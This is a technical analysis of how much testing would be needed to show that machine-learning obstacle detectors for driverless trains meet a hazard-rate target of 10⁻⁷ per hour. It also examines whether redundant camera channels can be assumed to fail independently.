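Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *An Intelligent Obstacle Detection Method for Rail Transit Scenarios*, used images closer to a driver's view. They took 3,000 images from video recorded during train operation, by day and by night, and kept a tenth for testing. The detector had to find boxes, people and billboards and draw a frame around each. It scored 87.1 per cent on a measure called mAP50, compared with 84.4 per cent for the standard model it was adapted from.

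Under mAP50, a detection counts as correct if the drawn frame and the true one overlap by at least half of the area they cover together. The score combines the share of objects found with the share of correct detections, over the whole range of possible alarm thresholds, and averages the result over the classes. It therefore does not mean that the detector missed 12.9 per cent of the objects. A train would run with one threshold, and the miss rate at that threshold could be better or worse than the score suggests. The three classes also leave out fallen trees and animals.

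*Smart Railway Obstruction Detection System using IoT and Computer Vision* (2026) does count whole events, though in a small trial with infrared and ultrasonic sensors. The infrared sensor alone detected every intrusion but produced 39 false triggers. When the ultrasonic sensor had to confirm each detection, the false triggers disappeared, but the system detected only 34 of 40 intrusions. Weighing the confidence of both signals raised the detection rate from 85 to 95 per cent, still with no false triggers. If a train's detector missed 5 per cent of obstacles and the train met two a day, the hazard rate would be 4.2 × 10⁻³ per hour, about 42,000 times the limit of 10⁻⁷.

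The Russian news site Profile.ru reports on a lidar system for driverless metro trains, which measures the tunnel with laser pulses. Its developers gave it a mathematical model of a normal tunnel so that it would detect any departure from the model without being trained on labelled classes of object. They use machine learning only to refine doubtful decisions. A normal scene would be harder to define on an open line with vegetation and changing weather.

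The system detected a person on the track in 58 of 60 frames at a distance of 55.5 metres, a rate the developers describe as practically 100 per cent. Braking at 1 m/s², a train could stop within that distance from about 38 km/h. If all 60 frames show the same person, they are evidence of only one successful encounter, which is little basis for predicting the next. The developers also cut false emergency stops from 10.3 to 1.8 per kilometre, which is still one every 50 seconds at an average speed of 40 km/h.

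## How much testing would show that the target is met?

To show with 95 per cent confidence that an obstacle detector's hazard rate is below 10⁻⁷ per hour, a railway needs about 30 million hours of operation without a miss. With 100 trains that each run 5,000 hours a year, this takes 60 years. The test is much shorter if the target is weaker, or if the line has so few obstacles that the detector can miss a larger share of them and still meet the target. Strong evidence from before the test can also shorten it, but is hard to obtain for a trained model. Developers may also have to restart the test each time they retrain the model.

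### The rule of three

Suppose that misses occur independently of each other at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of no miss in T hours is then

P(no miss) = e^(−λT).

If the miss rate λ were 3/T, the probability of getting through T hours without a miss would be e⁻³, or about 5 per cent, and a higher rate would make it lower. An engineer who has observed T hours without a miss can therefore state with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 3/T. For 99 per cent confidence, the bound is 4.6/T. Similarly, n independent encounters without a miss show with 95 per cent confidence that the miss probability per encounter is below about 3/n.

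| Limit per hour | Hours without a miss (95 per cent confidence) | Time for 100 trains |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁵ | about 7 months |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁶ | 6 years |
| 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁷ | 60 years |
| 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁸ | 600 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁹ | 6,000 years |

The Therac-25 radiation machine shows how little a clean record can prove. Schäbe and Braband roughly estimate that the machines had given 50,000 treatments before the first known overdose. By the rule of three, that record supported an overdose rate below 6 × 10⁻⁵ per treatment. By January 1987, on the same assumptions, there had been six overdoses in 100,000 treatments, a rate equal to that upper limit.

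Counting encounters with obstacles instead of hours does not shorten testing in ordinary service. If a train meets two obstacles a day, the limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour allows 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ misses per encounter, and the railway needs about 2.5 million encounters without a miss to show that the limit is met. At one encounter every 12 hours, that again takes 30 million hours.

The railway can save time by staging encounters, for example with dummies on a test track. A single track running one encounter every ten minutes, day and night, would still take 48 years to complete 2.5 million. But on a line with one obstacle in 2,000 hours, the allowed miss probability is 2 × 10⁻⁴ per encounter, and 15,000 encounters would be enough, which would take about 104 days. Showing that a system meets the safe.trAIn project's limit of 1 per cent per demand would take 300 encounters, or about two days. Staged tests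 can therefore support a claimed miss probability of one in a hundred, and perhaps one in several thousand, but hardly one in a million.

A detector also needs a true miss rate well below the limit to have a good chance of passing. Its chance of completing the required hours without a miss is 22 per cent if its true rate is half the limit, and 74 per cent if it is a tenth of the limit.

The test can continue after a miss. Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* explains a general formula from ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, in which the required hours increase with the number of failures. With one miss, the factor rises from 3 to 4.7, so the 100 trains would need 95 years instead of 60. Some engineers reject this approach for systematic failures and would instead correct the fault and start again from zero. Starting again with an unchanged detector would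 be invalid, because with enough attempts even a poor detector will complete a run without a miss by luck.

### Hours and integrity levels

Published tables that convert failure-free hours into SILs disagree. Braband and Schäbe cite their 2018 study with Gall, which gives a minimum of 3 × 10⁶ hours for SIL 1 and 3 × 10⁸ hours for SIL 4. By the rule of three, these hours support failure rates below 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁸ per hour. The first rate is at the strict end of the SIL 1 band, but the second is at the loose end of the SIL 4 band. The hours therefore increase only a hundredfold between the two levels, although the permitted failure rates differ by a factor of 1,000. Demonstrating a rate at the strict end of SIL 4 would take 3 × 10⁹ hours.

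*Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) uses the highest failure rate in each SIL band, which gives 3 × 10⁵ hours for SIL 1 and 3 × 10⁸ for SIL 4. Analog Devices uses the lowest failure rate in the SIL 2 band, which gives 3 × 10⁷ hours, and finds the same figure in IEC 61508. However, Schäbe and Braband cite IEC 61508 for 3 × 10⁵ hours at SIL 1, which corresponds to the highest rate in that band. A supplier who claims a SIL from operating hours should therefore state the failure rate that the hours support.

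Analog Devices suggests a possible reason for using the strict end. A component is usually only part of a safety function, so it may be allowed only a tenth of the function's permitted failure rate. This reasoning would apply to a neural network that shares its TFFR with a camera and a computer. The test hours needed also depend on the required confidence. ISO 26262 requires only 70 per cent, which reduces the hours for a rate of 10⁻⁷ from 30 million to 12 million. But a component whose true rate was exactly at the limit would then pass 30 per cent of the time.

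The 2003 edition of the railway standard EN 50129 recommended one million operating hours for high confidence by use at SIL 3 and SIL 4, with at least two years' experience on different equipment. A million hours without a failure supports a rate below 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is in the SIL 1 band. The recommendation makes sense as part of a safety case that also relies on analysis and controlled development, but the operating hours alone would not prove SIL 3 or SIL 4.

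Conventional signalling has now run long enough to support a much stronger claim. Short counted 7.1 × 10⁸ equipment hours without an accident, which supports an accident rate below 4.2 × 10⁻⁹ per equipment hour with 95 per cent confidence. But railways collected these hours after approving the equipment. When British engineers installed the first Solid State Interlocking in 1985, they had to rely on evidence of how it had been designed and checked. Much of that evidence is unavailable for trained models, so their developers need to rely more on testing than the signalling industry did.

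### Which hours count

Operating hours are evidence only if the assumptions behind the formula hold. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, report that many developers want to "put in the numbers" from their operating records and claim a SIL. They warn that this generally does not work. Besides a constant failure rate and independent failures, the formula assumes that the record contains every failure and that future inputs follow the same distribution as past ones.

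Hidden influences can break these conditions without anyone noticing. In one case, a developer assured the assessors that a program did not depend on GPS. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly. Failure-free operation in places with good GPS reception would not have revealed this dependence. An obstacle detector might similarly depend on the colour of the ballast.

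Many detectors also track objects from one image to the next, so their output depends on earlier images as well as the current one. Ladkin and Littlewood treat a whole sequence of inputs as one input in such cases, provided the software returns to a defined state afterwards. Some protection systems in nuclear power plants work this way. A supplier could design an obstacle detector to clear its memory between encounters, so that each approach to an obstacle would count as one trial.

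Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the past and future distributions must be identical, not merely similar. In their example, a particular combination of inputs puts software into a maintenance mode. If that combination is absent from the operating record but occasionally occurs in the new application, the software will keep failing despite its clean record. A detector could fail in the same way during the first heavy snow on a line.

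However, they go too far when they argue that exactly the same inputs would have to occur again. A pollster can estimate how an electorate will vote without polling every voter. Similarly, no two images a detector receives will match, but the probability of each kind of encounter has to stay the same. A railway would still find it hard to demonstrate that these probabilities stay the same over 60 years.

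Repeated tests of the same object add little evidence. Suppose a railway places 100 different objects on a test track and runs a train towards each one 1,000 times in the same conditions, and the detector recognises the object every time. If the detector always gives the same result for the same object, the railway has only 100 independent results, which support a miss probability below 3 per cent. The 100,000 runs would support a miss probability below 0.003 per cent only if they were all independent.

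The requirement to record every failure is especially difficult for obstacle detection. If the detector misses a person who then walks off the track, the hour looks like any other hour without an obstacle. Short describes the same problem with signals: if a signal wrongly shows that a train may proceed and nobody is there to see it, the failure will probably go unnoticed. If the railway discovers only a share d of the misses, T hours without a discovered miss support a rate below

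3 / (d · T).

A railway that discovered half of the misses would need 60 million hours instead of 30 million. It would also need evidence for the value of d.

### The limits of testing and the value of prior evidence

Ladkin and Littlewood name two 1993 papers as the standard works on this problem: Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* and Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Both conclude that testing alone cannot establish the extremely low failure rates that critical systems need. To show a rate of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour by testing, 1,000 copies of a program would have to run continuously for about 340 years without a failure.

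Littlewood and Strigini also consider what a clean record implies about the future. If engineers begin with no reason to prefer one failure rate to another, the probability that a program will run for a further t hours without a failure, after T hours without one, is

T / (T + t).

After 10,000 hours without a miss, the chance of another 10,000 without one is therefore 50 per cent. Suppose a railway wants a 99 per cent chance that its 100 trains will have no miss in ten years, or five million hours in total. It would first need 495 million hours without a miss.

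Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016) applies the rule of three to self-driving cars. American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles, so a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95 per cent confidence that it was at least as safe. With 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, this would take about 12.5 years. At that speed, the American drivers' rate equals 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour, which is close to the limit of 10⁻⁷ proposed for missed obstacles on freight lines. Fatalities are much harder to overlook than missed obstacles, so they would be easier to record.

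These calculations leave out everything engineers know before the test begins. Engineers can include that knowledge by using Bayesian inference, which starts with a probability based on it and updates that probability as results arrive. Conservative Bayesian inference uses only the prior knowledge that engineers can defend and assumes the worst about the rest. Ladkin and Littlewood cite 2013 work by Strigini and Povyakalo that combines a test record with evidence that a program contains no faults.

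A simple version shows how much this can help. Suppose that, before the test, engineers can justify a probability θ that the detector practically never misses an obstacle. They know nothing about its rate if it does miss some. In the worst case, the rest of the probability belongs to rates just above the limit L, which a clean record has the most difficulty ruling out. After T hours without a miss, the probability that the detector meets the limit is then at least

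θ / (θ + (1 − θ) · e^(−LT)).

The table gives the hours that bring this probability to 95 per cent for a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour.

| Probability before the test (θ) | Hours without a miss | Time for 100 trains |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 5.1 × 10⁷ | 103 years |
| 50 per cent | 2.9 × 10⁷ | 59 years |
| 80 per cent | 1.6 × 10⁷ | 31 years |
| 90 per cent | 7.5 × 10⁶ | 15 years |
| 95 per cent | None | None |

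Engineers who are 50 per cent sure before the test save almost no test hours compared with the rule of three. They have to be about 90 per cent sure to cut the test to a quarter of its length. Engineers with little prior confidence need more hours than under the rule of three, because that rule is not based on a worst-case assumption about the detector before the test.

For a small conventional program, a mathematical proof that the code matches its specification could justify a high value of θ. For a trained model, the claim that it never fails on any image is hardly credible. The engineers could instead claim that its hazard rate is at most 10⁻⁸ per hour, a tenth of the limit, which would lengthen the tests in the table by about 11 per cent. But they would be making this claim before the test, and it is stricter than the one that the test is meant to support. There is also no service record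 of similar detectors to show whether engineers who say they are 90 per cent sure are right nine times out of ten. The method is still useful because the engineers have to state in the safety case how much it relies on their judgement.

### The coupon-collector test

Gleirscher and colleagues propose a test that uses the network's internal structure. They reject the simple method of showing the network many obstacles and counting the misses, because it needs too many images. They quote an estimate that showing an error probability of 10⁻¹² would take about 10¹³ images.

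Their alternative comes from the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many packets a collector has to buy to obtain every card in a series. If there are 100 equally common cards, the average is 519 packets. If one card is in only one packet in a million, the average is about a million, because the rarest card determines how long the search takes. In the test, the images are the packets and groups of similar images are the cards:

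1. Engineers analyse the network mathematically and divide the images that it calls obstacles into classes. Two images belong to the same class if one can change gradually into the other while the network reports an obstacle all the way. Images of a car and a person may be in different classes, because every path between them passes through images that the network calls clear.
2. The engineers draw images at random from a database of obstacles on tracks until they have found at least one image from every class. This is one verification run.
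3. If a substantial number of images fit no class, the network has missed those obstacles. The developers retrain it with more examples, the engineers work out the new classes, and the runs start again.
4. After many successful runs, the engineers estimate how common each class is and how many images they must draw to be almost certain of covering all of them.
5. They then suppose that there is one more class, made up of obstacles that the network calls clear, and assume a probability for it. They calculate how many runs would almost certainly include an image from this class.
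6. They carry out the extra runs. If no such image appears, they conclude with the chosen confidence that the original set of classes was complete.

The last two steps need as many images as the simple method. If the undiscovered class has probability p, the chance that none of n images belongs to it is (1 − p)ⁿ, so 95 per cent confidence requires about 3/p images. For p = 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, that is again 2.5 million. The known classes are evidence of coverage, but they give no information about misses, which are obstacles that the network classifies as clear.

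For the result to hold, the database must also contain every kind of obstacle that trains will meet, in the right proportions, and each draw must be independent of the others. If it contains no bicycle lying across a rail, the test can't reveal that the network misses one. The 100 trains in the earlier example would need 60 years to photograph 2.5 million real encounters, at two per train per 24 hours of running. Even then, the test would give an error probability per image, which engineers would have to convert into one per encounter.

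Gleirscher and colleagues do not report running the test on an actual network. The misclassification probabilities in their risk calculation, from 2 to 10 per cent, are assumptions based on published results for other systems. They acknowledge that the test takes considerable effort, especially if the runs have to start again after retraining, and leave a detailed estimate of that effort to later work. To avoid repeated runs, they advise developers to search first for pairs of similar images of which the network recognises only one, such as images of two similar vehicles on a level crossing.

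Peleska and colleagues extend the test and add an upper confidence limit for the error probability. Their work was part of a project led by Airbus, and they hope to use the results later for aircraft that taxi, take off and land automatically. They chose freight trains as their example because the specifications and image data for aircraft were still insufficient.

### Simulation, shadow running and synthetic images

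A supplier can also accumulate test hours outside ordinary service. *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues, 2023) describes the sequence of tests in the safe.trAIn project. Developers first test the model alone, then the complete software in a simulation with real and synthetic data, and then the software on the train's own computer with physical sensors. In the first field tests, the detector runs in "shadow mode", processing the camera images without controlling the train. It operates the brakes only in later field tests.

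Simulation can produce enough encounters. If each approach lasts nine seconds, one computer could simulate 2.5 million of them in about 260 days, and 100 computers could do it in less than three. But the result applies only to simulated obstacles. Suppose one real obstacle in 1,000 is of a kind that the simulator can't produce, and the detector misses all of these. The true miss probability is then at least 10⁻³, however many simulated encounters the detector passes. To show that the simulator leaves out fewer than one real encounter in a million, engineers would have to compare it with about three million real encounters.

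Shadow running solves this problem because the images come from a real line. With 100 trains it would take as long as ordinary service, but an operator could install the detector on many more trains because their drivers remain in charge. A fleet of 5,000 trains would collect 30 million hours in about 14 months. At three images a second, they would record more than 300 billion images, far too many for people to check.

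The railway would therefore have to find misses by comparing the detector's output with something else, such as the driver's actions or another sensor. It would not discover obstacles that both had missed, and these are likely to be common because darkness and fog make obstacles hard for both people and cameras to see. Also, if the driver sounds the horn and a person leaves the track, nobody learns whether the detector would have recognised that person a few seconds later.

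Synthetic images can fill gaps in the data, such as children on the track at night in snow. Zeller and colleagues include them when preparing training and test data, along with unusual cases that developers collect deliberately. A test set with many unusual cases helps engineers find weaknesses, but they have to reweight its results to match conditions on the line. They also need to check that the detector responds to synthetic and real images in the same way. If the same image generator produced both the training and the test images, the network may have learned features that only this generator produces.

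### Retraining

A railway that had collected enough hours in service might not be able to count them after the model is updated. Zeller and colleagues expect developers to update models throughout a product's life, because operators discover errors, the surroundings change or the law requires new test cases. They note that railways now update safety-related software only every few months or years, as each new assessment takes a long time. Their process is meant to speed this up by automating the tests and producing evidence for the safety case along the way, but it can't reduce the hours in service needed to show that the target is met.

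If a retrained model is treated as a new component, as Schäbe and Braband's rule for corrected software implies, its operating hours are counted from zero. The 100 trains collect 500,000 hours a year. With yearly retraining, no version could support a rate below 6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is 60 times the limit of 10⁻⁷. With monthly retraining, the lowest rate would be 7.2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is too high for SIL 1.

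Starting from zero may be too strict if the new version behaves almost exactly like the old one. Engineers can sometimes show that a correction to conventional software affects only one function and keep the evidence for the others, but they have no comparable way to limit the effect of retraining. In the Bayesian calculation, the old version's record could justify a higher value of θ for the new version, but only to the extent that engineers could show that retraining had not introduced new misses.

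Recordings are easier to reuse than operating hours. Engineers can run every recorded encounter through a new version of the model and look for obstacles that the old version found and the new one misses. This works only if the camera stays the same and the developers keep the test recordings out of the training data. If they retrain the model on an obstacle that it missed in the test, its later success with that recording is weak evidence that it can detect other obstacles.

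Testing many versions on the same recordings also increases the number of encounters needed. Suppose a supplier trains ten versions before seeing any test results and wants at most a 5 per cent chance of accepting one that exceeds the limit. Each version has to pass at the 99.5 per cent confidence level, which raises the factor from 3 to 5.3. For an allowance of 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ per encounter, the supplier would need about 4.4 million recorded encounters instead of 2.5 million. If the developers use each version's results to design the next, this correction is no longer enough, and they need new recordings.

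## Can redundant detectors bring the hazard rate under the target?

Redundant detectors can bring the hazard rate under the target of 10⁻⁷ per hour, but on a busy line only if they almost never all miss the same obstacle. Gleirscher and colleagues calculate a rate of 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour for six camera channels that each miss 4 per cent of obstacles, assuming the channels fail independently. If all six shared more than about one in 33,000 of each channel's misses, the rate would exceed the target. Experiments with conventional programs and neural networks have found far more shared failures than would occur if failures were independent. The railway standard EN 50129 accepts redundancy only as protection against random hardware faults.

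### Six channels and a voter

The design has three modules with two channels each. In every module, one channel uses a neural network and the other uses conventional image processing. Each channel has its own camera, processor board, power supply and wiring, and the channels do not communicate with each other. A module reports an obstacle if either of its channels does. A voter compares the three modules' outputs and stops the train as soon as they differ, so the system overlooks an obstacle only if all six channels miss it.

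The disadvantage is that a false alarm in any channel also stops the train. In the earlier example, a railway allowed each train one unnecessary stop in 5,000 hours. If false alarms in different channels never coincided, each of the six channels could raise only one false alarm in 30,000 hours, or one in about 324 million images at three images a second. Developers could reduce false alarms by raising the thresholds, but each channel would then miss more obstacles.

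### The calculation

Gleirscher and colleagues begin with a fault tree of how one module could miss an obstacle. In one branch, the channels contradict each other and a transient fault stops the voter from responding correctly. In another, both channels fail at once, either because of their cameras or because both misinterpret the image.

Gleirscher and colleagues then turn the fault tree into a Markov model, which describes a system as a set of states and the rates at which it moves between them. The model follows one demand through sensing, interpretation, communication and voting, any of which can fail. A program adds up the probabilities of all paths ending in an unreported obstacle. The miss probabilities of the two channels remain variables, so engineers can insert measured values later. They find that camera and voter faults hardly affect the result, and that a module's failure probability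 is almost exactly the product of its channels' miss probabilities.

If each channel misses 4 per cent of obstacles, one module misses

0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016.

With two demands per 24 hours, the hazard rate for three modules is

(2/24) × 0.0016³ = 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour,

or one missed obstacle in about 330,000 years. This is roughly 300 times better than the target of 10⁻⁷.

The preprint gives a hazard rate of 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour for a single module, but its inputs give (2/24) × 0.0016 = 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. Peleska and colleagues give the higher figure in a later report, which shares two authors with the preprint. The error does not affect the result for three modules, which is calculated directly from the 0.0016.

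On the same assumptions, two modules would nearly be enough, with a hazard rate of 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which Peleska and colleagues describe as "only slightly above" the target. They suggest that with better channels, a railway could keep three modules but reduce unnecessary stops by letting the train continue if two of them reported clear track. However, the train could then continue when two modules missed an obstacle that the third had found, so to meet the target each channel could miss at most about 2.5 per cent of obstacles. That limit is close to 2 per cent, the lowest miss rate that Gleirscher and colleagues think published results support.

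### How many misses the channels may share

Gleirscher and colleagues call their assumptions "not unreasonable". The one with by far the greatest effect is independence, which allows them to multiply 0.04 by itself six times. Suppose instead that a share β of each channel's misses is common to all six channels. Even if the channels are otherwise independent, the hazard rate is then at least

(2/24) × 0.04 × β ≈ 0.0033β per hour.

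To keep this below 10⁻⁷, β must be below 3 × 10⁻⁵, or one miss in 33,000. The table shows the effect of a β of 1 per cent.

| Detector | Hazard rate per hour if all misses are independent | Hazard rate per hour if β is 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 3.3 × 10⁻³ | 3.3 × 10⁻³ |
| One module (two channels) | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Two modules | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Three modules | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ |

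If β is 1 per cent, the third module lowers the hazard rate by less than 1 per cent, and further modules of the same kind would barely lower it further. The redundant detector's hazard rate is still about 100 times lower than a single channel's, but it is over 300 times the target.

The permissible β depends on how often the train meets obstacles. If it meets one every 2,000 hours, the rough figure from the survey of Serbian drivers, up to one miss in 200 could be common to all six channels. If it meets one every 100,000 hours, the limit would be one miss in four. Redundancy might therefore be enough on a well-fenced line even if the channels often failed together.

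Bad weather could make all six channels miss the same obstacle, because they all use cameras. Gleirscher and colleagues accept that fog, snow and sandstorms can affect every camera, but they expect at least one channel to detect the problem. In thick fog, for example, successive images are identical and show no recognisable shapes, so the channel can report a fault and stop the train. They therefore exclude weather from their analysis of independence. This argument works when the images show nothing at all, but in light fog or at dusk they may still show the rails and signals clearly while a person 500 metres away is barely visible. All six channels would then be more likely to miss the person, and none would report a fault.

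### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Software engineers tested a similar independence assumption in the 1980s. They hoped that if several teams wrote the same program separately, a vote among the versions would override each team's mistakes. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities work from one specification, without communicating, to write a program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. When Knight and Leveson ran the versions on a million random inputs, several failed on the same input significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Most of the shared failures came from a few kinds of mistake, particularly in geometric calculations.

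*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. Of 69 programs in three programming languages, 48 passed the initial tests. Two or more of those 48 failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 if they had failed independently. Many of these failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

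Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a majority vote among three. If the programs had failed independently, the average for three would have been below 0.5. The benefit depended on which programs voted together. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed. The other 5,452 therefore failed on an average of about 416 inputs, more than the average single program. The railway design is more cautious than a majority vote because any one channel can stop the train, but it can't help when all six channels make the same mistake.

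Eckhardt and Lee had explained in 1985 why separate development does not make failures independent. As *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) summarises the theory, some inputs are hard for everyone. Let θ be the probability that a newly developed version fails on a particular input, and let p be the average of θ over all inputs. The probability that two versions both fail is then

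P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ).

The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Otherwise, the two detectors fail together with a probability greater than p², even if the teams that develop them have no contact.

An example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that 5 per cent of obstacles are difficult and each channel has a 50 per cent chance of missing one of these, while it misses only 1.6 per cent of the others. The average is still 4 per cent. For any particular obstacle, the six channels succeed or fail independently, as if each tossed its own coin. All six miss a difficult obstacle with probability 0.5⁶, or one in 64. The hazard rate is then

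(2/24) × 0.05 / 64 = 6.5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour,

which is 650 times the target, although nothing connects the channels except the difficulty of the obstacles.

Littlewood and Miller extended the theory in 1989 to versions that teams develop by different methods. For two methods A and B, the formula becomes

P(both fail) = p_A · p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

If the inputs that are difficult for one method tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the pair performs better than independent versions would. This is the best theoretical argument for combining a neural network with conventional image processing. A network might miss an unfamiliar object that a simple rule detects as a break in the line of the rail. But both methods will have difficulty detecting a person in dark clothes at night, because the camera image contains too little information.

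Channels can also share data and definitions, as well as difficult inputs. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* describes two supposedly independent checks on data from a satellite catalogue. Both imported the same set of constants, so they always interpreted a status code the same way. Someone found the errors only by going back to the catalogue's own definitions. Six obstacle detectors might similarly use one map to decide which objects are on the track. If the map were wrong, all six could detect a car on the track but wrongly place it beside the line.

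### Correlated errors in networks and sensors

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, measured the correlation between two neural networks' errors on the same images. The correlation is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the networks always fail together. The images were handwritten letters and small colour photographs of animals and machines. They varied whether the two networks had the same training data, the same architecture and the same method of setting the initial weights.

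| Training data | Correlation for letters | Correlation for photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 0.71 | 0.73–0.74 |
| Separate | 0.57–0.58 | 0.65–0.66 |

Changing the architecture or the initial weights barely affected the correlation. Training the networks on separate data reduced it but also made them less accurate. Gottschalk and colleagues then sorted the images by how uncertain the networks were, to see whether difficult images explained the correlation. Among the images with the highest uncertainty, the correlation fell to about 0.25 for networks trained on separate data, which was still too high to treat them as independent. Among the images with the lowest uncertainty, it was close to 1. The networks probably make few errors on these images, but those errors are the most worrying for a redundant detector because neither network's uncertainty gives any warning of them.

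For two channels with a miss probability p and a correlation ρ, the probability that both miss is approximately

P(both miss) ≈ ρp + p².

With p = 0.04 and ρ = 0.57, the probability that both channels miss an obstacle is about 0.024, or 15 times the 0.0016 that Gleirscher and colleagues use for a module. The second channel would find only about four in ten of the obstacles that the first missed.

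These measurements do not give β for a railway, because the networks were small, the images were not of railways, and both networks in each pair received the same image. A network and a conventional program should have less in common than two networks, but the six-channel design has three of each, so it also depends on independence within each group. Even if the two groups were independent of each other, the design would meet the target only if at most about 2.6 per cent of a channel's misses were common to its whole group. If the figure were 57 per cent in both groups, the hazard rate would be about 4 × 10⁻⁵ per hour.

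Developers can also train networks to make different errors. Gottschalk and colleagues added a penalty for shared errors during training, which brought the average correlation down to zero but made the individual networks less accurate. In an experiment with three-dimensional digits, they gave each of up to five networks a view of the same digit from a different direction. This reduced the correlation more efficiently than the penalty did, but not enough to match the performance of independent networks.

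Different kinds of sensor should help more than different views. Gleirscher and colleagues recommend adding radar or lidar to reduce the hazard rate further. Lidar doesn't need daylight, so it could find the person in dark clothes whom every camera misses. According to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the assumption that sensors fail independently holds reasonably well for isolated environmental conditions, such as direct sunlight that blinds a camera but not a radar. It can fail when software delays or freezes the data before the system combines them, or when the calibration between sensors is wrong, so that their measurements no longer match although each sensor appears healthy.

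These descriptions of possible faults do not show how often camera, lidar and radar miss the same obstacle. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes a way to compare a camera detector with a lidar detector object by object and relate their disagreements to the objects' characteristics. A railway could use this analysis to learn where a second sensor helps. To estimate β, however, it would need data on the obstacles that both detectors miss, which do not appear as disagreements.

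### Testing for independence

Gleirscher and colleagues recognise that they have to demonstrate independence, and they propose a statistical test. The engineers show the same images to both channels, a neural network and a conventional program. For each image, an algorithm identifies the pixels that were essential to each channel's result, and the engineers record them in a separate grid of ones and zeros for each channel. They then compare the grids using a chi-squared test, a standard test of whether two quantities are related. If the grids are related, the developers retrain the network with other data or change its structure. If not, Gleirscher and colleagues conclude that the two channels' misses are independent. They report no results from the test.

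The test can't establish whether two detectors fail independently, because it compares their grids rather than their misses. Two good detectors that recognise the same person should both rely on the pixels that show the person, so their grids ought to be related. The test could therefore reject a pair of detectors because both work well. Two detectors can also use different pixels and still fail together. One might rely on the head and the other on the legs, and both would miss a person who is too faint against the background. Independent grids would guarantee independent misses only if misses depended on the grids alone, but they also depend on what the image shows.

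Engineers could apply the chi-squared test to the misses themselves, but it still could not detect a β as small as 3 × 10⁻⁵. Suppose two channels each miss about 400 of 10,000 independent images of obstacles. If the misses are independent, the channels share about 16, give or take four. A β of 3 per cent would add about 12 shared misses, which the test would usually detect. A β of 3 × 10⁻⁵ would add only 0.012, too few to distinguish from chance. The channels could therefore pass the test with a β not far below 3 per cent, which gives a hazard rate of almost 10⁻⁴ per hour, nearly 1,000 times the target. The engineers would need almost nine billion images for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a β of 3 × 10⁻⁵.

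It would be more efficient to count the obstacles that all six channels miss, because independent channels would almost never produce one. But this is the same as testing the complete detector, which takes about 2.5 million encounters without a miss. Gottschalk and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for two channels. The number of examples needed to show that their correlation is low enough is approximately

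N ≈ z² / P,

where P is the permitted failure probability of the whole system and z² is about 2.7 for the lowest level of confidence they consider. With the allowance of 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ per encounter, N is about 2.3 million.

If engineers could assume that the channels fail independently, they would need far fewer test encounters. Each of six channels could miss 10 per cent of obstacles, since 0.1⁶ is 10⁻⁶. About 47 encounters per channel without a miss would then be enough to show with 95 per cent confidence that the system met its target. Without that assumption, the other 2.5 million encounters are needed, in effect, as evidence for independence. Gleirscher and colleagues replace them with the chi-squared test. Their coupon-collector test cannot show independence between channels, because it examines the errors of one channel at a time.

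### The restriction in EN 50129

Even good evidence of independence would not make the calculation acceptable under the current railway standards. Gleirscher and colleagues acknowledge that EN 50129 allows suppliers to use redundancy to achieve fail-safe behaviour only against random hardware faults. A supplier may count a second processor as protection against a breakdown of the first. Misses that result from imperfect training are not random hardware faults, so the supplier may not count a second detector as protection against them and multiply 4 per cent by 4 per cent.

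The restriction makes sense because the two kinds of failure occur differently. Two processors with separate power supplies rarely break down in the same second, and engineers can use service records to check how often it happens. Two detectors face the same obstacle at the same moment, so both may miss it if it is difficult for both. However, the rule ignores how different the detectors are. A camera and a lidar with separately developed software get no more credit against misses than two copies of the same network, although they are surely less likely to both miss the same obstacle.

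Because of this restriction, Gleirscher and colleagues also rely on ANSI/UL 4600, which lets a supplier take failures from imperfect training into account, but the supplier must still show that the channels are independent. They also cite another rule in EN 50129 to argue that the system need not detect simultaneous faults in all three modules, because each module fails less than 2 × 10⁻⁴ times per hour. Almost all of these failures are misses, so the argument applies the rule to failures for which, by their own account, EN 50129 gives no credit for redundancy. A simultaneous miss in all three modules is also the event that β measures, and when it happens the voter receives three matching reports of clear track.

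## Can the AI be kept outside the safety function?

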